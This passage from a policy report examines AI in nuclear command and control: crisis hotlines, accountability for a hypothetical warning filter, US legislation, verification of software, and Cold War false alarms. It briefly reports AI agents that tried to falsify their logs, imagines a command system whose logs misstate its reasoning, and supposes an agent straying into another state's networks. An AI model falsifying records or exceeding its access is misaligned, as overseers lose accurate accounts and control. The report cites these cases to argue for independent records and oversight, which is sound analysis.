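The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for sending notices. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce a great many notices, while Chan's would not cover an agent that had entered State B's missile-warning system but not yet harmed anyone. A low threshold for nuclear command and a high one for everything else would probably work better. Sisson wants both countries' leaders to learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command.

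Triolo added that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents to the government. Otherwise, an official who picks up the phone might know less about the incident than the company's engineers do.

### Will anyone answer, and will anyone believe it?

The existing US–China military hotline gives reason to doubt that hotlines would work in the half hour a missile takes to arrive. The Straits Times reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned that hotline's usefulness because Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer.

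Governments can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance which messages duty officers may send without a leader's approval, such as a report that an agent has left its assigned network and engineers are shutting it down. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for making a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine messages about minor incidents would at least show whether anyone answers. However, Freeman's account suggests that the Chinese leadership would be reluctant to let officers send such messages.

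A message also has to be believable, and an attacker has every reason to call its attack an accident. Suppose State B puts the chance that an intrusion is deliberate at 10 per cent. If State A would call it an accident in either case, its message should not change that figure at all. Now suppose State A also hands over the agent's passwords and a list of every machine it entered. It would do this after 90 per cent of real accidents but during only 10 per cent of attacks, because an attacker would lose its access. The chance that the intrusion is deliberate then falls to

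(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012, or about 1 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that the channel's designers should focus less on the communication link and more on what an honest state could send that a lying state would not.

The hardest objection is that a state may not know its own system has made an error. While State A's officers believe the filter, they think they are under attack and see no mistake to report. An agent that falsifies its logs, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do, could lead State A to sincerely deny an intrusion. State B, with evidence of the intrusion on its own servers, would conclude that State A was lying.

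One reply is that a state can report its actions instead of its errors. State A can use the hotline as instructed when its bombers disperse, even if it does not know the alarm is false. Jiang's category of "still under investigation" serves the same purpose for cyber incidents, since it lets a government avoid a denial it might have to withdraw.

State B can also help, because it knows that it has launched nothing. If State A tells it about the warning, State B can deny the launch and offer evidence that State A can check, such as leaving bombers parked in the open where satellites can see them. State A should not rely on the denial alone, since a real attacker would also deny the attack. State A's leaders may also refuse to reveal that they have detected anything, for fear of exposing what their satellites can see. Lower alert levels delay a launch even if the two states never communicate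 and nobody has recognised the error.

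## Who answers for a failure, and who can check the safeguards?

A state can believably explain a false alarm to another state only if it has a way to find out what went wrong. In the frameworks, arrangements for doing this are called "accountability", but the word covers a named person who approves a system, a record that lets investigators reconstruct an error, and an outside body that can reject a system or punish its misuse. A state can easily have one of these without the others.

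The threat of punishment after a mistaken nuclear war would deter almost nobody, because there might be no court left to impose it. People have to be held accountable earlier, when they decide whether to accept a system and after errors that do no harm.

### Who signs for State A's filter?

Suppose State A holds an inquiry into the false alarm that made it disperse its bombers. The head of procurement bought the filter because it had sorted 99 per cent of the test cases correctly. A general approved it for service. Six months later a contractor's engineer lowered the threshold to catch fainter launches, and treated this as routine maintenance. On the night of the alarm, an officer accepted the alert within two seconds, as officers there usually did. All four followed the rules. The inquiry may well blame the officer, who was closest to the alarm and had the least influence on the design.

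Signature requirements help only if they cover every decision that changes the risk, and in State A nobody had to sign for the new threshold. The table shows one way to fill such gaps.

| Decision | Who could sign | What investigators would need | Who could object from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the filter | Head of procurement | All the test results, including failures | National audit office |
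| Putting it into service | Head of the warning service | The conditions that the tests covered | Independent test office |
| Changing the threshold | A named safety officer | Old and new values, and the expected false alarms | Independent test office |
| Installing an update | The same safety officer | The exact version and its new test results | Independent test office |
| Discarding a hot spot | Nobody, case by case | The raw image, the score and the threshold | Inspectors who sample the log |
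| Passing on an alert | Officer on duty | What the screen showed, and for how long | Accident investigators |

Since nobody can sign for every discarded hot spot, whoever approves the threshold has to answer for all the discards that follow from it.

Most of these records are easy to store. Raw images of State A's 10,000 launch-like events a year, at 100 megabytes each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Recording what the officer saw is harder but just as important, because a log of the filter's scores would not show that the low-confidence mark appeared on the screen in small grey type.

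A language model or agent should not write the only record of its own work. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI-enabled command system whose logs show flawless authentication and a confirmation from an ally, even though the system disregarded the ally's message in its reasoning. This hypothetical case gives a reason to keep a separate recording of everything that goes into and out of the system.

### The American offices

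The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes dividing the work among several US offices. Strategic Command and DARPA would draft the risk assessment with the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence policy and programmes, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads. The Pentagon's digital office would help to apply the assessment and would also have to make sure that officials complete the assessments and understand them. The memo does not give anyone the power to stop a system that does badly.

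Its proposal to widen the Nuclear Weapons Council would bring AI specialists in earlier. The council endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs between them, so a specialist there could question a requirement before it was written into a contract. The council's current members are senior officials from the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Energy Department. DARPA and the digital office could join as full members or sit on a subcommittee. A subcommittee would be easier to arrange because the law does not specify the council's subcommittees.

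This seems worth doing, but it would not create an outside body, since the new members would also come from the Pentagon. According to the memo, the council also works mainly on matching warheads to the missiles and aircraft that carry them, so it might never review a filter for warning satellites.

Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the commander of US Strategic Command leads the whole NC3 enterprise and has a dedicated centre to help, but that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations. The commander may therefore have to answer for software that another service bought and maintains. General Cotton, who then held the post, promised in a March 2025 statement to the Senate that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". That principle is sound, but an investigator would also need to know which humans were accountable.

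### What a fail-safe review would look for

The United States undertook an independent fail-safe review under its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Su and colleagues propose that any further review also cover AI failures and threats to information security.

The terms of a review determine whether it would catch a fault like State A's. Hays describes US nuclear control as an "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never be usable without that order. Fail-safe reviews deal mainly with the "never" half, but State A's filter would threaten the "always" half if it discarded a real launch. Reviewers who looked only for unauthorised use would also miss a retaliation order based on a false alarm, because the order would be authorised. To catch that case, they would have to treat use based on a leader's false belief as a kind of mistaken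 use.

Reviewers could follow the whole chain from the satellite to the leader, including the data that the filter and the radar share. No single office in State A has a duty to do this. But the findings would soon be out of date, since a review every ten years would cover only one of the many versions of the filter in service during that time. Reviewers can also usually only advise, so a ministry can accept their report and change nothing.

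### What Congress can refuse

Congress can withhold money until a condition is met, and the defence authorization act for 2026 does this for a programme linked to nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that section 1509 limits funds for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. The limit lasts until the defence secretary supplies a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI is central to the programme's plans for analysing data, and that integrating NC3 is one of its five lines of effort. The condition in section 1509 concerns management, but Congress could attach a safety condition in the same way.

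The 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), many aim to speed up AI adoption, while others require standards. Section 1512 calls for a security and governance policy for all the Pentagon's AI, covering risks such as poisoned data. Section 1533 creates a team to write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of models. Section 1507 bars the secretary from abolishing certain cyber red teams without a certification to Congress.

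None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes is specific to nuclear systems. A policy for all Pentagon AI should cover software at Strategic Command, but it would not cover the nuclear laboratories, which belong to the Energy Department.

A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act goes further and would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee did not adopt Senator Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban AI in nuclear targeting. State A's filter would be legal under either rule.

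The draft's record-keeping rules matter more for accountability. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and give their operators enough information to monitor them. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. State A's false alarm belongs in such a repository, but it is unclear whether the rules would cover warning software. The Senate Armed Services Committee summarises them as covering autonomous weapons and "AI capabilities", a broad term, but many of the requirements concern the use of force, and a filter that sorts hot spots does not select targets.

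Even a well-designed repository would hold only the errors that somebody noticed and was willing to report. If State A's officers expect a report to end their careers, they will send few. Civil aviation protects pilots who report many kinds of honest mistake, and a nuclear force could similarly protect officers who report false alarms. Missed launches are a harder problem because the officers do not know about them.

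The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. The review is currently based on a directive that the department can rewrite, and President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026, five days before the committee finished its draft. The committee would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, in addition to the earlier staff cuts.

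The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It passed 216 to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July in protest over the war with Iran. The act had still not passed by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, so the next Congress may be more interested in such rules.

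The House Armed Services Committee has separately published a proposal for a report every four years on the modernisation of US nuclear forces and their command system. That interval is reasonable for a submarine, but a warning filter could go through dozens of updates between reports.

The Pentagon might not obey a law that Congress passes. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* says the administration has responded to limits in the 2026 act by denying that Congress has the authority to impose them, or by refusing to comply. The article argues that Congress must then rely on its control of money, its investigations and, in the extreme case, impeachment. These are slow and imprecise ways to settle a dispute about a filter's threshold, but a condition on funds at least takes effect without the Pentagon's cooperation.

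Suppliers can also refuse to allow certain uses of their models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and Liang writes that the Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive action. But a supplier is a poor substitute for a public body, because it answers to its owners and may have no way to see what its model is doing once it runs on a classified network.

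### Equivalents in other nuclear-armed states

Less is public about who holds these roles elsewhere. India has described its chain of authority in some detail. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, an executive council advises that council, and a cabinet committee has reviewed readiness, targeting and alert procedures, according to an October 2025 report by Su and colleagues that also covers most of the other states. In France, the defence ministry's ethics committee has called for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions AI performs. Its opinion is non-binding and concerns military AI in general.

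Pakistan has proposed that every state have a national mechanism for oversight, investigation and redress covering autonomous weapons. This proposal comes closer than most official texts to covering both records and an outside body. Pakistan also endorsed the 2024 Seoul blueprint, which includes a sentence on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. That commitment is stronger than anything in Pakistan's statement before the 2025 UN vote. Neither the proposal nor the blueprint specifies who approves Pakistan's own warning software.

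Britain's Ministry of Defence disclosed its research on the risks in answer to a question from the House of Lords. A parliament can therefore ask about such research, but an answer like that gives it little to act on.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier SIPRI paper (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), notes that China proposed in 2021 that each state set up an accountability mechanism to ensure human responsibility for military AI. Russia's nuclear doctrine treats receiving data on missile launches as one of the steps that bear on nuclear use, so it matters who vouches for that data. In talks on autonomous weapons, however, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily announce who is responsible for the software that supports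 them.

### Why satellites cannot see software

A missile silo takes months to dig and cannot move, so a rival can count it by satellite. Satellites cannot show what is inside, so arms control treaties have used inspections to find out. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that experts built a detector to tell the two apart by their neutrons, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Both sides could accept the result because it was a physical measurement that either side's specialists could repeat.

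Random inspection also works well for missiles. Suppose State A promises to keep one warhead in each of 100 silos but secretly puts more in ten of them. An inspector who opens ten silos at random has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. State A cannot easily remove the extra warheads between the announcement and the inspector's arrival. It could, however, replace forbidden software in seconds and restore it after the inspector had left.

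Su and colleagues point out in the March paper that AI need not change a weapon's physical signature. A command centre that uses AI can look the same in satellite images as one that does not. They add that it is even harder to find out how much AI influenced a decision, and at what stage. There may also be no factory to watch, because a military can adapt an existing model. In 2024 the Chinese military built an intelligence analysis tool by adapting a language model that the US company Meta had made publicly available.

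A proper inspection would need the model's weights, code, training data and logs. State A has good reason to refuse, because an inspection meant to prevent a war by mistake could help State B plan a deliberate attack. With a copy of the filter, State B could run millions of simulated launches through it until one scored below the threshold, then build its attack around that result. The March SIPRI paper describes the necessary access as "practically impossible", even between states that cooperate.

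Even full access might not settle the matter. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers cannot yet interpret a neural network well enough to produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. State B might have every parameter of State A's crisis adviser and still be unable to predict what it would recommend in a severe crisis.

### What State A could show

State A could still offer State B some evidence without opening the whole system to inspection. The assessments in the table are inferred from how software works. No nuclear-armed state has tried these measures on AI in its command system, as far as is publicly known.

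| Offer | What State B could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine that lists required approvals | What State A says its officers must do | Whether they do it |
| A demonstration of an alert | That the system can wait for a person | Whether it always waits |
| An exchange of test methods | Which faults State A looks for | Whether it found and fixed them |
| Visible physical separation | That no link existed in one place at one time | Whether a link exists elsewhere |
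| Dated fingerprints of the logs | That nobody changed a log afterwards | Whether the log was true to begin with |

A demonstration can prove that a system has one feature, but not that it lacks another. If State B's officers see a false alert halted at a supervisor's screen, they know that State A has built this safeguard, but not whether a wartime setting bypasses it. The visit might still be useful to State A, because its own officers would have to agree on the correct procedure before showing it to a rival.

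Testing methods are easier to exchange than results because they are less secret. State A could explain how it tests tired operators without revealing how often they fail, but it would be reckless to tell State B that a certain sequence of gas burners fools the filter. Su and colleagues suggest in the March paper that like-minded states begin with common standards for testing and red-teaming, and exchange results in the longer term. This would be much easier for allies than for rivals, but rivals are more likely to mistake each other's actions for an attack.

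Physical separation gives the strongest evidence because inspectors can trace the cables. They might be able to partly verify the Future of Life Institute's proposed air gap this way, particularly if the launch equipment is old and simple. But they would need to enter some of the most secret rooms in the country, and they could not rule out a second route or a cable that engineers connect later. Even perfect separation would not prevent a leader from believing a false warning.

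The secrecy problem may be partly solvable. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, includes the European Union and 30 countries, some with nuclear weapons and some without. Su and colleagues think its work may offer lessons for building confidence where states cannot share information. Some similar methods exist for software. State A could use the zero-knowledge review that Wehsener and colleagues describe to prove that a program passes an agreed test. But State B would also have to know that the same program runs in the command centre, and somebody would have to go inside to check.

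The fingerprints avoid that difficulty because they verify less. Each day State A could send State B a fingerprint of that day's warning log, a short code that would reveal nothing about the contents. After an incident, State A could hand over the log for one day, and State B could confirm that nobody had rewritten it to support State A's account. This would make a hotline message more credible while revealing little secret information, but it could not show whether the log was false when State A's system first wrote it.

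### Pledges that nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the lack of verification to the many governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. State B would therefore be unwise to rely on State A's published list of approvals, since State A would publish one even if it were being dishonest.

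The reply is that much of the effect of such pledges is domestic. The United States made biological weapons a federal crime to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, which let prosecutors bring cases whether or not other states complied. Human control has followed a similar path on a small scale. General Cotton's 2025 statement, made under a president of the other party, repeated word for word the 2022 posture review's sentence on keeping a human "in the loop", and Congress put a related principle into section 1638. A US official who is asked to approve a system without a human check can now cite both. This is evidence that the wording survives a change of government, but not that anyone has rejected a system because of it.

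Pledges are also easier to believe when keeping them requires little sacrifice. Few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them, so State B can probably trust State A's promise that a human will make the final decision. A promise to slow down the warning system, or to have people check more of what the filter discards, takes State A time and staff every day. These promises would do more to address false warnings, but State A would also be more tempted to break them.

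State A could make its promises more credible by giving a domestic body the power to enforce them. For example, a law could bar the warning service from changing the threshold without the consent of an independent test office. State B could not see the threshold, but it could read the law and find out whether the office had a budget and staff, and it would notice if State A cut them.

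## Did earlier nuclear safeguards reduce accidents and miscalculation?

Many of the measures in the AI frameworks date from the Cold War, including second sources of warning, human approval, hotlines and advance notice of launches. Their record is the closest thing to field evidence. It includes four well-known false alarms that ended without a launch, but it is much less useful for estimating how much any one safeguard lowered the risk.

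| Alarm | Fault | Time to decide | What stopped it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | Test data reached live warning screens | Three to seven minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack | A separate site for testing |
| United States, June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into messages | Three to seven minutes | The same, and the numbers made no sense | A new message format and a rule to compare sources |
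| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds looked like missile launches | Under half an hour | The duty officer did not believe the warning | Apparently, satellites with a second angle of view |
| Russia, January 1995 | A research rocket looked like a submarine's missile | Perhaps ten minutes | Satellites probably showed no wider attack | A plan for a joint warning centre |

### Test data on live screens

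On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters for missile warning. NORAD had been testing software on its warning computers, and the test scenario had reached the live display. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, saw it too. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

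In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a report in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have picked them up detected none. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

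By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown assured Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, which could be consistent with Brown's account. Kimball (2019) contradicts Brown, writing that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was well placed to know, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

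NORAD had seen the danger of testing on live computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that it had asked for a separate test system, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million. Brown had already told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, during a test of a new radar, a simulated target was mistaken for a real one, and NORAD called a conference to evaluate it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) discounts this case because the radar was not yet in service.

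### A faulty chip

The next serious alarm came from a safety check, the messages NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that these messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The first false display lasted six seconds. The next, on 3 June, caused half an hour of confusion, described in the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

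| Minutes after the first false display | Event on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends its emergency conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's screen indicated that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were shown different attacks.

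The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedure, this conference prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

Engineers added a software check to catch the fault. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause, and the false numbers came back. The new check did not identify them immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. It later changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which it previously could not see. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication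 of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before doing so.

Accounts disagree about which false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski was told of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, and UPI (2019) also reports that analysts saw the apparent November attack at 3 a.m. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while Forden says the November one began shortly before 9 a.m.

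### Sunlight and a research rocket

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported several missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring bunker, did not pass the alert to his superiors. Forden quotes Petrov's reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Its designers had tried to avoid this problem by aiming the satellites at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. But that night the sun, the satellite and the US missile fields lined up unusually. The satellites had been in service for about a year, and Su and colleagues cite the alarm as an example of the danger of relying on immature automation.

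In Forden's account, Petrov's judgement rather than a second sensor stopped the alarm. Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it depended on how he expected a war to start. It would have failed against a small strike on Soviet command centres, and Forden thinks a false report of hundreds of missiles might have led to a launch. The political climate made the error more dangerous. A speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike.

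The evidence for this alarm is weaker than for the American ones because it comes largely from interviews with Petrov, not from official records of the time. The Soviet Union apparently responded by launching satellites into a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflected sunlight.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it resembled a US Trident missile on a path that could blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with his military advisers.

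Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. But he also infers that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the US missile fields. That inference is uncertain, but if it is right, "poised" seems too strong. The alarm was still serious enough to reach the president, which none of the US alarms did.

### How often the warnings were wrong

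Hart and Goldwater published counts for the 18 months that included the November and June alarms. Officers at the US command posts held a missile display conference whenever sensor data needed evaluation. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference followed. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
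|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a decaying rocket body appeared on radar to be a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to spend the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one initially appeared to be heading towards the United States.

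The other two were the November test data and the June chip. NORAD spokesmen estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, which would mean three to five cases in 18 months. Roughly half of these faults therefore led to a threat assessment, compared with about one in 70 of the possible threats that officers evaluated. These numbers are very small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Officers dealt with odd sensor readings every day, whereas an error introduced after the sensors could appear on their screens as a complete attack. State A's filter would also sit between the sensors and the officers.

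Nobody has published comparable counts for the years after the repairs. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD had addressed the faults but that "the false events have not stopped". Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and prominent critic of high alert levels, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. This suggests that the rule to compare sources may have reduced the consequences of errors more than their number. NORAD was also replacing radars and computers at the time, so the rule may not be the only cause of the improvement.

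Frequent false alarms might also lead officers to ignore a real one, a danger Brown raised with Carter in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it, a situation the false alarms did not test.

### Locks, keys and bombers

Coded locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that its crew does not normally hold. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for US nuclear weapons in Europe. In a Minuteman control centre, the two-person rule requires two officers to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

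No unauthorised launch of a nuclear weapon is publicly known, with or without these safeguards. US missile submarines went without externally supplied codes until the 1990s, and British crews armed some bombs with a simple key until 1998. The lack of known unauthorised launches is therefore poor evidence that the locks prevent them, though these cases do not prove that locks are unnecessary, because the crews had other checks.

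A lock also works only if its operators use it properly. Blair claimed that SAC, worried about delay in a war, set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies that anyone ever used such a code to launch a missile or prepare it for launch. If Blair was right, the locks provided almost no protection for years, even though official policy required them.

Two-person rules work best when the two people's mistakes are independent. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Crews at several stages were supposed to check whether the missiles carried warheads, but each group relied on the one before, and none caught the error. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

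Accident counts give a clearer before-and-after comparison, but for a different safeguard, the end of routine US airborne alert flights by nuclear-armed bombers. The United States ended these flights after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in January 1968. The Pentagon's official list of accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980 has 32 entries. Thirty are from before February 1968, an average of about 1.7 a year, and two are from the next 12 years, an average of one every six years.

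Ending the flights probably explains much of this decline, since bombs in storage are not on planes that might crash. But missiles were also replacing bombers, and the list covers only accidents that the Pentagon chose to count. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, so the decline is in accidents, not accidental detonations. It is still one of the best results for any nuclear safeguard, and it came from having fewer weapons in dangerous places rather than from better locks. De-alerting is the closest equivalent among the measures in the AI frameworks and related proposals.

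### Hotlines, ships and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the US ship Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area only to help the ship. The message explained a military movement that Soviet leaders might have misread, though nobody knows how they would have reacted without it.

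The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline, and had agreed in 1976 on messages for reporting nuclear incidents, but they still treated the 1979 false alarm largely as an opportunity for argument. Five days after the alarm, Brezhnev complained through his ambassador that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington took almost three weeks to reply, and called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". An adviser at the State Department thought the reply insulting. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see a US alert on their own screens and respond to it. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

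The May 1972 agreement on incidents at sea was more routine. US and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and set up regular meetings between the two navies to discuss violations. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

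That is an official's judgement, not an independent count, and other things had changed. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms in the same week as this one, and the US Navy shrank after the Vietnam War. Despite the agreement, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over the right to sail there. Even so, the rules probably helped, because captains knew exactly what not to do and each navy had a regular chance to complain. An equivalent for AI would need equally specific rules, such as a list of networks an agent may not enter.

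In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement extended this to all tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. A notice could have explained the Soviet training launch of March 1980. Norway sent advance notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but by most accounts it never reached the Russian radar crews. When a notice prevents an alarm, there is no record of it, so the successes are impossible to count.

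The United States later proposed a joint centre in Moscow where Russian and American officers would share warning data, but it never opened. Forden doubted that it would have helped, because Russia would not have trusted the United States to warn it of an American attack. A notice sent two weeks before a scientific launch is easier to believe than a reassurance during an alarm, but it helps only if it reaches the radar operators.

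### Sagan and the reliability theorists

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that safeguards can cause accidents. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex, fast-moving system sometimes combine in ways no designer foresaw. Each safeguard adds parts that can fail and new ways for them to interact.

The bomber that crashed in Greenland is one of Sagan's best examples, because its flight was a check against false alarms that could have caused a terrible one. The bomber was circling near the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the United States lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. It crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the United States would have lost contact with both the base and the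 bomber, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

The June 1980 alarm fits the same argument. The false report of an attack came in a message meant to confirm that the warning lines were working, and a conference called to end the alarm led to another aircraft taking off.

Sagan also argues that military organisations are bad at learning from near misses because they protect themselves from blame. The 2012 National Security Archive account summarises his complaint that officials blamed a cheap chip or someone with the wrong tape, rather than flaws in the system's design. The documents support this. NORAD kept no records of false data from faulty equipment before June 1980. Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but wanted to pursue the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Petrov later said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his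 logbook.

The opposing theory comes from Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. These organisations put safety first, keep backups, train constantly, let people close to a problem act on it, and study their mistakes. La Porte replied to Sagan that he and his colleagues had described how certain organisations achieve good results and had never claimed that good management makes accidents impossible.

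The alarms also give this side some support. In both US cases, officers trusted a second source of data over a frightening display, as their training and equipment were meant to let them do. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. NORAD also learned from the first alarm, since it launched no fighters in June. Within a year, the public could read detailed reports by two senators and by Congress's auditors, though only after the press had reported the alarms.

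Sagan can cite the error in a near miss and the reliability theorists can cite the recovery, so it is more informative to ask whether the same mistake happened again. Sagan does better on this test, because simulated data was mistaken for real data again less than four months after Brown called a recurrence impossible, and the repair made after 3 June failed on 6 June. The reliability theorists have the better case on backups, provided that the backups really are separate.

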